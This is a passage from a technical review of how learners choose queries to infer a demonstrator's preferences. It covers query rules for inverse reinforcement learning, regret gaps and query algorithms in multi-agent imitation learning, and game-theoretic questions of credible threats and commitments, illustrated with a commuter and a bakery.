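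They also tried the rule on a robot learning where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. The learner generated 50 random arrangements and asked for a demonstration in the riskiest one. Its placement errors were smaller than when it asked about arrangements picked at random, and its estimated upper bound stayed above the actual worst-case error. The demonstrations came from a program with a known preference, and the physical robot only carried out what the learner had learned.

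Value at risk can lead the learner to ask in the wrong place. Suppose a driver meets two forks, one after the other. A wrong turn adds four minutes at the first and 20 at the second, and the learner doesn't know which way is right at either. The possible loss is 24 minutes from the first fork and 20 from the second, so the learner asks about the first. The answer removes only the four-minute risk, when asking about the second fork would have removed the 20-minute one. Asking for a whole journey from the first fork avoids this problem, because the demonstration covers both forks.

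### Uncertainty that no answer removes

In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a rule for choosing where a whole demonstration should start. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* calls it the only earlier method designed for this purpose and gives its score for a starting state s₀ as:

score(s₀) = E[Σₜ H(sₜ)], where H(s) = −Σₐ π̂(a|s) log π̂(a|s)

The learner's prediction π̂ averages the demonstrator's policy over the posterior, and H(s) is the entropy of the predicted action in state s. The rule sums this entropy along the trajectory the learner predicts.

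The problem is that action entropy combines uncertainty about the reward, which an answer reduces, with uncertainty from the demonstrator's inconsistency, which would remain even if the learner knew the reward perfectly. At the mud, the commuter's answer has 0.999 bits of entropy. As calculated earlier, 0.80 of these are information about m, and the other 0.20 come from her inconsistency.

Suppose the road then divides into two identical lanes. She is equally likely to pick either, so her choice has one bit of entropy. But the learner already knows that the lanes are equally good, so it can't learn anything from her answer. The rule still ranks the lanes slightly above the mud as a place to ask.

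Bajgar and colleagues built a gridworld in which this fault is fatal. It has 36 squares, and the demonstrator can move in four directions or stay put. The goal is worth 100 points and an ordinary square is worth −1. The rewards for mud, water and lava are unknown, except that each is between −100 and 0, and the learner has to infer them. The bottom left square is a jail with a negative reward and no exit. Every action there has the same result, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks each of the five with equal probability. The entropy of that choice is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions. A demonstration that starts in the jail stays there, so the entropy is at its maximum at every step.

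The learner therefore asks for a demonstration from the jail every time and learns nothing from it. But with either of the two rules in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning*, the learner found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

The action-entropy rule had the same fault on random maps without a jail, so forbidding questions about the jail would not be enough to fix it. On a map of 64 squares, the rule stopped making significant progress after about 50 queries because it kept choosing states with several similarly good actions. Bajgar and colleagues saw a related pattern on a random map of 49 squares, where the rule did better than random questions at first and then levelled off. Early on, most of the entropy comes from the learner's uncertainty about the reward. As that uncertainty shrinks, the demonstrator's inconsistency accounts for a growing share of the entropy.

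### Asking about the learner's own mistakes

The two rules in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* use expected information gain, so they ignore the demonstrator's inconsistency. They differ in what the information is about. Reward-EIG measures how much a demonstration τ would tell the learner about the reward r. PAC-EIG measures how much it would tell the learner about its own mistakes, E:

Reward-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; r), PAC-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; E)

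I is the mutual information, also called expected information gain. To define E, the learner compares its chosen action in each state with every alternative. It classes its choice as correct if the alternative is no better, approximately correct if the alternative is better by less than a small threshold, and incorrect otherwise. The comparison assumes optimal behaviour after the first action, so a later mistake doesn't count against an early choice, as it would with value at risk.

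The learner has to make these comparisons one alternative at a time. Suppose it can take a safe action worth 0, and it knows that one of two other actions is worth 50 and the other −100, but not which. If it takes the safe action, it knows for certain that it is losing 50 points. A rule that scored queries by how much they reveal about the total loss would therefore give every query a score of zero, although one answer would probably reveal which action is worth 50.

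The table gives all the scores for single-action queries at three of the commuter's junctions, with β = 1 and even odds on each unknown. The learner currently takes the detour at the mud, and so loses three points if m is −1.

| Score | Mud or detour | Two identical lanes | Main road better by 1 or 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of action probabilities, in bits (2009) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Vote total W, where the lowest is best (2013) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
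| Value at risk, in points (2018) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Action entropy, in bits (2023) | 0.999 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Reward-EIG, in bits (2025) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.07 |
| PAC-EIG, in bits (2025) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Reward-EIG gives the main road a small positive score because the commuter's answer would give a little information about how many minutes the road saves. This makes Reward-EIG the better rule for understanding the commuter, while PAC-EIG is better for driving for her.

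PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A policy meets this standard if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it loses less than ε compared with the best policy. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning* proves that a learner using PAC-EIG will get there. If no policy meets the standard yet, there must be a state where the learner has a real chance of making a serious mistake. The demonstrator would tend to act differently there depending on whether the learner is mistaken, so a question about that state brings at least a certain minimum of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can ask only so many such questions before it meets the standard. With |S| states and |A| actions, the expected number is at most:

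4 ln(3) |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ |S|² / (δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

The proof allows for a demonstrator who makes mistakes, and it rules out getting stuck forever, as in the jail. But the formula is useless for predicting how many queries the learner will need. For 100 squares and five actions, with β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ at 0.1, it gives about nine trillion, while in a simulation with those settings the learner met the standard within 50. The paper doesn't claim the bound is tight.

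That simulation used a variant of PAC-EIG that weights each possible mistake by how often the learner's policy visits the state. The demonstrator started from one of only two squares, so large parts of the map hardly mattered. The weighted rule reached zero loss by the 50th query and clearly beat the others. Without the weights, PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG and value at risk. On a map of 64 squares where journeys could start anywhere, both new rules beat the older ones except value at risk, which roughly matched them. The 2025 rules have a guarantee and avoid known traps, but in these tests only the weighted variant clearly beat value at risk, the rule from 2018.

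### One action or a whole journey

Each of these loops can ask for a single action or for a whole demonstration. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two, choosing both kinds of question by expected information gain. Demonstrations averaged 8.8 actions. A demonstration taught the learner more than a single action did, but less than the same number of separately chosen actions. After the first action, the demonstrator chooses the path, which may pass through states that the learner already understands.

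A whole journey was therefore worth between one and nine well-chosen answers. A simulation can't measure how long a person takes to give each, so it can't show which form takes less of their time. The comparison also depends on the map: in the gridworld with the jail, most of the information came from a few squares, and a learner that asked for single actions did nearly as well per query as one that asked for journeys.

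### Travelling to the question

So far the learner has been able to ask about any state without going there. A robot in an unfamiliar building can't do this, because it doesn't know which rooms exist or how to reach them. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) studies a learner that starts every episode in the same place, has to move through the environment, and gets the demonstrator's recommended action only in the states it reaches.

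This learner doesn't know the transition function either, so it can misread a recommendation. In the paper's example, four paths lead to different objects, and the demonstrator recommends the path to a carrot. The demonstrator might like carrots best, or might prefer the treasure on another path but know it is very hard to reach. The learner has to explore the paths to tell these explanations apart.

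Their algorithm, AceIRL, plans its exploration as if uncertainty were a reward. For each action a in state s at step h, it calculates C, a limit on how wrong its estimate of the reward could be. C shrinks as the learner visits the state more often, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. The learner then adds up the uncertainty that it could meet from there to the end of the episode:

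Eₕ(s,a) = Cₕ(s,a) + Σ P̂(s′|s,a) max Eₕ₊₁(s′,a′)

P̂ is the learner's current estimate of the transition probabilities, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The algorithm also caps E at the largest error possible in the remaining steps. In the simpler version of AceIRL, the learner follows the route with the largest E, collects the demonstrator's recommendations along it, updates its estimates and plans again. It stops when E at the starting point is small enough. The full version also predicts how much the next round of exploration will reduce the uncertainty, and concentrates on policies that could still be optimal.

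Lindner and colleagues prove that the simpler version needs at most about T⁵R²SA/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the length of an episode, R the largest possible reward, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Doubling the length of an episode therefore multiplies the bound by 32. They give the same bound for a learner that can jump to any state and samples them all equally, so having to travel doesn't worsen the guarantee. The bound limits the number of samples but not the danger of collecting them, and a physical robot that used this method would have to go to the edge of a staircase to ask about it.

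### Answers that are faithful by construction

In the simulations, the demonstrator was a program that answered questions using the same policy it used to act. The learner knew the form of that policy, and usually the exact value of β. These tests can therefore show which questions are worth asking if demonstrators answer as they would act, but not whether people would answer that way.

Brown and colleagues came closest to using a human demonstrator by driving a simulated car on a three-lane motorway themselves, using a keyboard. They then looked at which situations the learner selected for queries. They had no known reward to compare with, so the test couldn't show whether the answers would have improved the learner's driving.

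Unfaithful answers would also make the stopping rules unreliable. If m is −8 but the commuter says once that she would cross the mud, the learner's 95% value at risk there falls to zero, so it stops asking about the mud. The PAC standard has the same weakness, because its probabilities come from the learner's own posterior.

A wrong model can also make the learner waste questions. A person in the jail might say "stay" every time, because moving is pointless. A learner that assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour and used the action-entropy rule would still predict that all five actions were equally likely, so it would keep asking.

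### Where the questions fall

None of the results above include the share of queries that concerned states the demonstrator would avoid, though there is limited evidence from two tests. Lopes and colleagues tested their rule on a map with a goal and a puddle that the demonstrator had to avoid, and in the run they describe, the learner asked about states around both. In the motorway test, the learner's questions shifted towards less frequent and unusual situations as it saw more ordinary driving.

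A high share wouldn't necessarily be a good sign. In the jail gridworld, the action-entropy rule spent every query on a square that any competent demonstrator avoids. By contrast, the most successful rule in the test with two starting squares gave weight only to states that the learner's own policy visits. This is sensible for a lone driver, because a learner that never takes the hill road loses nothing by not knowing how to drive there.

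However, the weights depend on the transition function. If oncoming drivers always wait at the single-lane bridge under that function, meeting one halfway across has a weight of zero. The learner then has no reason to ask what the commuter would do there, no matter how badly its own response might turn out if a driver didn't wait.

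## Why replies to deviations matter when several agents interact

Oncoming drivers wait for the commuter at the single-lane bridge, but if a machine takes over her car and reverses whenever it meets a van, they will stop waiting. The machine therefore needs to know how she would respond if a driver didn't wait, which never happens while she is driving.

### Markov games and equilibria

In a Markov game, each agent has its own reward, and the next state depends on every agent's action. The number of steps in the game is the horizon, H.

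Tang and colleagues add a mediator, the navigation app in their example. At each step, the app privately recommends an action to each driver. Its policy σ gives the probability of each combination of recommendations in each state. A disobedient driver follows a rule φ that replaces some recommendations with other actions, such as "when told to wait at the bridge, go".

If no driver can gain by adopting such a rule while everyone else obeys, the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium. For example, the app could toss a coin each morning to decide whether the commuter or an oncoming van crosses first, and tell the other to wait. Whoever hears "wait" can infer that the other driver heard "go", and so does better to obey. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose independently, without a shared coin, and each agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so no other policy would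 earn that agent more against them.

### The value gap and the regret gap

Let J_i(σ) be the total reward that driver i expects if everyone obeys σ, and J_i(σ,φ) the total if driver i follows φ and the others obey. The demonstrator is the earlier version of the app, with policy σ_E. Tang and colleagues compare it with the learner's policy σ in two ways:

value gap = maxᵢ [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)]

regret gap = R(σ) − R(σ_E), where R(σ) = maxᵢ max_φ [J_i(σ,φ) − J_i(σ)]

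The value gap is the most that any driver loses from the change of app if everyone obeys. The regret, R(σ), is the most that any driver could gain by disobeying. The regret gap is how much larger this gain is under the new app. For a lone driver the two gaps are always equal, because the best policy she could switch to doesn't depend on which app she ignores.

Suppose the old app always tells the commuter to cross first and the van driver to wait. Waiting costs him two minutes. If he drives onto the bridge anyway, the old app tells her to stay where she is, and he loses three minutes backing out. The new app was trained on ordinary mornings and gives the same advice on them. But the van driver never drove onto the bridge instead of waiting on those mornings, and if he does so now, the new app tells her to reverse, so he gets across without losing any time.

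The value gap is zero, but the regret gap is two minutes. Under the old app, the van driver would lose a minute by disobeying, so the regret is zero. Under the new app, he would gain two minutes by disobeying, so the regret is two minutes.

Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts:

J_i(σ,φ) − J_i(σ) = [J_i(σ,φ) − J_i(σ_E,φ)] + [J_i(σ_E,φ) − J_i(σ_E)] + [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)]

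For the van driver, this is 2 = 3 − 1 + 0. The −1 is what he would gain by deviating under the old app, which the learner can't change. The 0 is the difference between the apps when everyone obeys, which the learner can reduce by imitating the demonstrations. The 3 is the difference between the apps once he deviates. It depends on what the old app would have recommended with a van on the bridge, which can't be observed on ordinary mornings.

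Even with a regret gap of zero, the new app could lead to a different equilibrium in which nobody wants to disobey it but everyone's journey takes longer.

### A perfect match that fails

The small game in which one agent's disobedience leads to an unseen state shows how large the regret gap can become. Two agents share the same reward. At the start, both the demonstrator and the learner recommend action 1 to each agent. If both agents obey, they pass through a row of states that give no reward. If agent 1 takes action 2 instead, the game moves to a state they never reach when both obey. There the demonstrator recommends action 3 to both agents, but the learner recommends action 1.

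From that state, the agents can reach a second row of states only if agent 1 takes action 2 while agent 2 takes action 1. Each step in that row is worth one point. Under the demonstrator's advice, agent 2 takes action 3, so agent 1 can't reach the row alone and gains nothing by deviating. Under the learner's advice, agent 1 can reach it by deviating twice, and collects a point at each of the remaining H − 2 steps. The regret gap is therefore H − 2, or 98 points in a game of 100 steps, although the learner matches every action in the demonstrations.

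Both agents would benefit from the deviation in this game because they share the reward. The regret gap measures the incentive to disobey, but whether disobeying harms anyone depends on the game. In the bridge example, the van driver gains at the commuter's expense.

Inferring a reward doesn't solve the problem. Tang and colleagues analyse a joint form of inverse reinforcement learning, which trains in the environment until the group's behaviour matches the demonstrations. This training usually protects a single agent from compounding errors. But it compares only the states that the obedient group visits, so even a perfect match doesn't determine behaviour in the other states. Knowing the drivers' true rewards might not be enough to predict that behaviour either. If a van and the commuter meet on the bridge, each does best to reverse if the other is certain to stay put, so there are two stable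 outcomes, and the rewards don't show which one the drivers expect.

### Covering every state or asking about it

Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms for reducing the regret gap. Both guarantees assume that mistakes are recoverable, meaning that one wrong step changes any agent's total reward by at most u if the group follows the demonstrator's advice afterwards. On the bridge, u might be a few minutes, but it can be as large as the whole journey if a mistake can cause a head-on collision.

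The first algorithm requires the demonstrator to visit every state with a frequency of at least β. Even then, behavioural cloning, which simply copies the demonstrator, can have a regret gap as large as a constant times εuH/β, where ε is its average error on the demonstrated states. The gap grows as β shrinks because the errors can be concentrated in rare states. Suppose a van is on the bridge in one demonstrated state out of a thousand. A learner that gives the wrong advice every time this happens has an average error of only 0.001, but a van driver who notices the error can trigger it every morning by taking the bridge.

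MALICE (Multi-agent Aggregation of Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) corrects for this by reweighting the demonstrations. For each deviation, it weights the learner's error in a state by the state's frequency under that deviation divided by its frequency in the demonstrations. It then trains the learner against the worst deviation. This reduces the bound to a constant times εuH, but ε is now the reweighted error, which is harder to make small. A state that makes up a thousandth of the demonstrations can receive a weight of up to 1,000, so a few examples may determine what the learner does there. If the demonstrations never show the state, the weight is infinite and there are no examples to reweight.

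BLADES (Bend Learner, Aggregate Datasets of Expert Suggestions) doesn't need coverage because it can query the demonstrator. It extends DAgger to deviations by other agents. In each round, for every agent and every possible deviation, the learner runs its current policy once with that agent deviating in that way. It asks the demonstrator what to recommend in the states these runs reach. The rest of the loop is the same as in DAgger.

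The bound is again a constant times εuH, where ε is the learner's error in the states the worst deviation leads to. If ε is 0.01, u is three minutes and H is 100, εuH is three minutes. If a single mistake can ruin the whole journey, so that u is 100 minutes, εuH is 100 minutes.

Neither algorithm is practical as it stands, because both go through every deviation one by one. A deviation assigns an action to each pair of state and recommendation, so with only ten states and three actions, each agent has 3³⁰ of them, or about 200 trillion. Tang and colleagues call the algorithms idealised and leave practical versions to later work. Their bounds also don't give the number of queries the learner needs to reach a given ε.

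### What demonstrations alone can achieve

In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) calculate how many demonstrations or queries are enough. They mainly consider zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and their demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium. They measure the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response to the other's learned policy. The gap is zero for an exact equilibrium.

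In their version of behavioural cloning, the learner copies how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. If the demonstrator took an action on seven of ten visits to a state, the learner takes it 70% of the time. In a state that never appears in the data, it chooses uniformly at random. On the bridge, the learner would stand firm half the time and reverse half the time. A van driver would lose 1.5 minutes on average by challenging it and two minutes by waiting, so he would challenge it.

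The risk depends on the concentrability coefficient. Each state has a ratio, which is how often the state would arise if one player followed the demonstrator and the other played a best response to the learned policy, divided by how often it arises in the demonstrations. The coefficient is based on the largest of these ratios. If a deviating van driver can cause an encounter every morning but the demonstrations show an encounter on one morning in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000. Freihaut and colleagues prove that cloning's Nash gap is at most proportional to the coefficient divided by the square root of the number of demonstrations, so the learner may need a million times as many demonstrations to compensate for a coefficient 1,000 times as large.

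If the demonstrations never show an encounter, the coefficient is infinite. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for every method without queries, there is then a game in which the expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), equivalent to one point at every step. Infinitely many demonstrations don't help, and neither does knowing the transition function. The point about the transition function goes beyond Tang and colleagues' result, because a learner that knew where each action led in their game could steer back to familiar states. Freihaut and colleagues rule this out by making every pair of actions in the unseen state lead somewhere different.

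Demonstrations are enough in some games. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that a learner reproduces the equilibrium exactly if the demonstrator visits every state and the learner matches how often each action occurs in each state. Matching only how often each state occurs isn't enough, because different actions can produce the same state visits but very different rewards.

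They also find that full coverage isn't required when each demonstrator has a dominant strategy, meaning a policy that is best whatever the others do. The most profitable deviation from the learned policy is then to behave as the demonstrator did, which leads back to demonstrated states. With n players, the Nash gap is at most 2nε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the cloning error on those states. A commuter choosing between empty roads has a dominant strategy, but a van driver at the bridge doesn't, because his best move depends on whether she will stand firm.

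In general, the learner can't use its error on the demonstrations to work out how exploitable it is. Bergerault and colleagues prove that even the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error is as hard to compute as a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. This holds even when the whole game is known.

### Finding the states that a deviator would choose

A learner that can query the demonstrator still has to choose where to do so without going through trillions of deviations. Freihaut and colleagues propose two algorithms. The simpler one, MAIL-BRO (Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Best Response Oracle), assumes that the learner can obtain a best response to any policy it proposes. In each round, the learner plays its current policy against an opponent using that best response, stops in one of the states that come up and asks the demonstrator for an action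 there. It then makes that action more likely in that state, and does the same for the other player's policy. Each new opponent exploits the remaining weaknesses, so the queries go to the states where mistakes matter.

But a best response depends on the reward, which the learner doesn't know. MURMAIL (Maximum Uncertainty Response Multi-Agent Imitation Learning) replaces the supplied opponent with one that the learner can train itself. This opponent ignores the game's real reward and tries to reach states where the learned policy μ differs most from the demonstrator's policy μ_E. It earns:

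Σₐ (μ_E(a|s) − μ(a|s))²

If the commuter would always stand firm and the learner does so half the time, the sum is 0.5 when a van is on the bridge and zero wherever the two policies agree. The trained opponent therefore drives onto the bridge, the demonstrator answers "stand firm", and the learner adjusts. Freihaut and colleagues call this opponent the maximum-uncertainty response. No real opponent can find more disagreement on average than one trained to look for it, so once the trained opponent finds hardly any, no best response can find much either. This solves the problem that the weighted rule for a lone driver would never ask about the bridge.

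The learner doesn't know μ_E, so it estimates the sum by asking the demonstrator the same question twice. If the answers are A and A′, the estimate is:

[1 if A = A′, otherwise 0] − 2μ(A|s) + Σₐ μ(a|s)²

On average this equals the true sum, provided the two answers are independent draws from the demonstrator's policy.

These extra questions greatly increase the number of queries MURMAIL needs. Both algorithms need on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds to reach a Nash gap of ε. MAIL-BRO makes a fixed number of queries per round, so halving ε multiplies its total by 16. MURMAIL also trains an opponent in every round, which takes about 1/ε⁴ queries each time, so its total grows like 1/ε⁸ and halving ε multiplies it by 256.

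Freihaut and colleagues tested MURMAIL and cloning in the game from their impossibility proof. They mixed the game's two equilibria in different proportions to vary how well the demonstrations covered the important states. When the coefficient was infinite, cloning failed but MURMAIL still reduced the Nash gap. When it was finite, cloning could be more efficient. These results confirm the theory, but the game was built to make cloning fail.

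### Moves that would be foolish against the demonstrator

The first paper left open whether demonstrations might be enough if they covered every state that an opponent could profitably bring about against the demonstrator. In an October 2025 follow-up, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues use a three-state game to show that even such demonstrations are not enough.

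In the first state, player 2 chooses between moving to a state where nobody scores and playing a version of matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and the payoff depends on whether they match. This version favours player 1 if he plays it correctly, so player 2 never enters it against the demonstrator, and the demonstrations don't show how to play it. Once a learner takes player 1's place, player 2 can enter and exploit its mistakes. Similarly, a van driver may do well to challenge the machine that replaces the commuter, even if challenging the commuter herself would be foolish.

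The relevant coefficient, C_max, has to include best responses to every possible policy, since the learner might end up with any of them. The follow-up proves that a learner without queries may need on the order of C_max/ε² demonstrations. If C_max is infinite, the expected Nash gap can stay at (H − 1)/60 or more regardless of the amount of data. Cloning needs at most about C_max²/ε² demonstrations, so no method without queries can improve on its dependence on ε.

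The follow-up also introduces a much cheaper algorithm with queries, MAIL-WARM (Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with reward-free warm-up):

1. The demonstrator controls one player. For every state and every time step, the learner practises reaching that state at that step with the other player.
2. The learner replays randomly chosen policies from this practice and records the demonstrator's action in each state that comes up.
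3. The players swap roles, and the learner repeats the first two steps.
4. The learner clones the demonstrator's actions from the recorded games.

MURMAIL has to train a new opponent whenever the learned policy changes, whereas this practice is needed only once because it doesn't depend on the learned policy. The table compares how the methods scale.

| Method | What it requires | Growth in demonstrations or queries | Effect of halving the error |
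|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Demonstrations with finite C_max | C_max²/ε² | 4 times as many |
| MAIL-BRO | Queries and a supply of best responses | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times as many |
| MURMAIL | Queries | 1/ε⁸ | 256 times as many |
| MAIL-WARM | Queries | 1/ε² | 4 times as many |

Suppose each method that uses queries needed 1,000 of them to reach some level of error. Reducing the error to a tenth of that level would take 10 million queries with MAIL-BRO, 100 billion with MURMAIL and 100,000 with MAIL-WARM. No method's query count can grow more slowly than 1/ε² as the error ε shrinks, because even in a single state the learner needs that many answers to estimate how often the demonstrator picks each action. Similarly, a pollster needs four times the sample to halve the margin of error.

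The formulas are not useful for setting an actual query budget. MAIL-WARM's bound also includes H⁷S³A³, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. With 72 states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁶ queries, before counting any constants.

The follow-up tested the algorithms on a three-by-three grid, where two players race to a goal and the winner takes a point from the loser. The game has 72 states because the players can't share a square. Cloning's Nash gap stopped falling, even when the demonstrations mixed several equilibria and so covered more states. The gap kept falling for both algorithms that use queries, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL. Unlike the three-state game, this race wasn't designed to make cloning fail.

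### Carrying answers over to similar states

These algorithms learn about each state separately, so they learn nothing about a lorry on the bridge from an answer about a van there. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes each state and action with a list of features. If an unseen state has features similar to those in the demonstrations, the learner can act sensibly there without a query.

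Viano and colleagues tried cloning in the same race with three sets of features. It failed when every state had its own features and when they used 80 features based on the players' relative positions. With 262 features from a neural network, its Nash gap fell to zero. Good features can therefore replace queries, but they say that finding such features is difficult and depends on the game. Estimating beforehand whether cloning is safe with a given set is still an open problem.

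Their algorithm with queries worked with both feature sets on which cloning had failed. Its bound grows with the fourth power of the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states. Going from 288 features, one for each state-action pair, to the 80 relational ones reduces the bound by a factor of about 170 if nothing else changes. In the test, the learner also improved faster with the smaller set.

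For larger games, Viano and colleagues built a version with neural networks, in which an exploring opponent again looks for unfamiliar situations. Programs that play perfectly answered the queries. In noughts and crosses, the learner brought its Nash gap down and cloning didn't. In Connect Four, where the first player can always force a win, they measured how often the learned first player won:

| Opponent | With queries | Cloning |
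|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response to the learner | 21% | 0% |
| Perfect program, noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Perfect program, noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Perfect program, noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

Queries helped against every opponent, but a first player who made no mistakes would have won every game. The 21% figure shows that an opponent looking for weaknesses could still find many.

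### What the answers have to be

All the theorems about queries assume that an answer comes from the demonstrator's true policy in the queried state. The demonstrators in the experiments were programs, so this assumption held automatically. It is harder to meet in a game than for a lone driver, because good play may have to be unpredictable.

In ordinary matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. Suppose a person plays this way but always says "heads" when asked. A learner using MURMAIL's formula would estimate a disagreement of 0.5 even when its own policy was already correct, and would move towards always showing heads. An opponent who noticed could then win every round. By contrast, a lone commuter who sometimes takes the town road but always answers "the ring road" still gives the learner a good policy for driving to work.

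The algorithms also give the demonstrator different roles. In MURMAIL, as in DAgger, the learner acts and the demonstrator only labels the state. In MAIL-WARM and the algorithms of Viano and colleagues, the demonstrator controls one player while the other explores, so every answer takes effect. A person in this second role would face the deviations, at least in a simulator, instead of imagining them. But the theorems require the demonstrator's policy to depend only on the current state and, in some versions, the time step. A person who has met a hundred vans that drive onto the bridge for no apparent reason might reply differently than she did to the first.

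If a demonstrator's answers differ from what she would actually do, the learner copies the answers, and how exploitable it is depends on the direction of the difference. If the commuter would reverse but says that she would stand firm, the learner stands firm and is harder to exploit than she is. If she would stand firm but says that she would reverse, the learner reverses, and the van driver gains two minutes from every challenge. The guarantees hold if the answers form an equilibrium, whether or not anybody would act on them.

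Even a faithful answer shows only how the commuter would reply, not why. She might stand firm because reversing would take her longer, or because her reputation for standing firm keeps vans off the bridge. Nash and correlated equilibrium don't distinguish these cases, because both count each agent's gains from the start of the game and don't require the reply to benefit her once a van is in front of her. A learner that takes her place on the same bridge can copy the reply without knowing the reason. But if the council builds a passing place halfway across, a commuter who stood firm to save time will pull in, while one protecting her reputation may still refuse.

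## Whether an answer shows a preference, a commitment or a bluff

A learner that can't build a passing place needs another way to find out why the commuter would stand firm. Game theorists have studied the same question in a simpler setting, where a business announces how it would respond to a competitor.

### An entry game

A town has one bakery, and a rival is deciding whether to open a second. If the rival opens, the baker can share the market or fight by cutting her prices until both lose money. Economists call the baker the incumbent and the rival the entrant.

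| What happens | Rival's payoff | Baker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | 4 |
| The rival enters and they share | 2 | 2 |
| The rival enters and the baker fights | −1 | −1 |

The rival always stays out, so the learner never sees how the baker responds to competition. The rival's choice shows only what the rival expects the baker to do. Entering earns the rival 2 if the baker shares and −1 if she fights, so staying out is better only if the rival thinks a fight is more than two-thirds likely.

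The learner asks the baker what she would do if the rival entered, and she answers "fight". Fighting earns her 3 less than sharing, so a standard reward learner has to add at least 3 to her reward for fighting, as if she enjoyed price wars. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, adding exactly 3 would make her fight only half the time. If she answers "fight" 95% of the time, the learner has to add 5.9. A price war would then be worth 4.9 to her, more than the 4 she gets from having the town to herself. A machine that ran the bakery to maximize this reward would therefore do better if a rival entered and it started a price war.

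She might have such a preference. In laboratory ultimatum games, some people give up money to punish a stingy offer. But two other explanations need no extra reward. Her answer may express a contingent commitment that deters rivals, or she may be bluffing and would share if a rival entered.

### Credible and non-credible threats

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) distinguishes warnings from threats. Someone giving a warning says what he would want to do anyway, such as call the police on a trespasser. Someone making a threat says he will do something that he would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. If the baker enjoys price wars, her answer is a warning. Otherwise it is a threat, and the rival has to decide whether to believe it.

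The usual test of a threat is backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works towards the first. Once the rival has entered, the baker gets 2 from sharing and −1 from fighting, so she shares. The rival foresees this and enters. But the game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the rival stays out and the baker plans to fight. The rival can't gain by entering, because that would bring −1 instead of 0. The baker can't gain by changing her plan, because she never has to carry it out.

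The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter kind of equilibrium in 1965 to exclude such cases. A subgame is the part of a game that begins at one decision and includes everything that can follow. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' plans form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The plan to fight fails this requirement in the subgame that begins when the rival enters. Selten named this equilibrium "subgame perfect" in his 1975 paper *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He also pointed out there that the normal form of a game, a table of every player's complete plans and their payoffs, doesn't show which equilibria are subgame perfect. A learner therefore has to know the order of moves. The regret gap doesn't reveal an empty threat either, since it is zero for any learner that copies the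 baker's whole plan.

A learner that assumes subgame perfection can explain the baker's answer only by concluding that she likes fighting or that she is bluffing. Schelling showed how a threat can be credible even if she doesn't like fighting. She can change her own incentives in advance, for example by signing a contract to pay a third party if she ever shares the market, or by staking her reputation on not sharing it. The penalty has to exceed the 3 points she would gain by backing down. With a penalty of 4, sharing would bring her −2 and fighting −1, so she would fight. A rival who knows this stays out, and she never incurs the penalty. With a penalty of 2, sharing would still bring her 0, so the rival would enter and she would share the market and incur the penalty.

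People need the same device to make promises. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but can't, because the prisoner has no way to commit to staying silent afterwards. Someone whose promise works then has to keep it, so a learner can observe this in ordinary demonstrations. The learner has to ask about threats, because nobody carries out a threat that works.

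### Twenty towns

Selten (1978) described a game in which a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) sets it out in detail. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to enter, and everyone sees what happens. The chain earns 5 in a town where the rival stays out, 2 if it shares the market and 0 if it fights.

Fighting in the last town can't deter anybody, so the chain shares there. The rival in the 19th town knows this, so a fight in that town can't deter anybody either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first town. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, every rival enters and the chain always shares, earning 40. But if the chain fought the first seven rivals and this frightened off the next nine, it would have earned 45 by the 16th town. Selten thought it plausible that deterrence would work, and he called the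 conflict with the formal analysis the chain-store paradox.

Trockel describes two models from 1982, by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts, in which deterrence is rational. The rivals believe there is a small chance that the chain always fights, either because it profits from fighting or because it can't do anything else. Each fight makes this seem more likely. An ordinary chain is therefore willing to fight early rivals, and most of them stay out. It shares the market only towards the end, when it has few rivals left to deter.

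These models imply that a learner can't always tell whether a chain prefers fighting by watching it fight. In an early town, an ordinary chain deliberately behaves like one that profits from fighting. The learner would have to see or ask about the last town, where only a chain that prefers fighting would still fight.

### Policies chosen in advance

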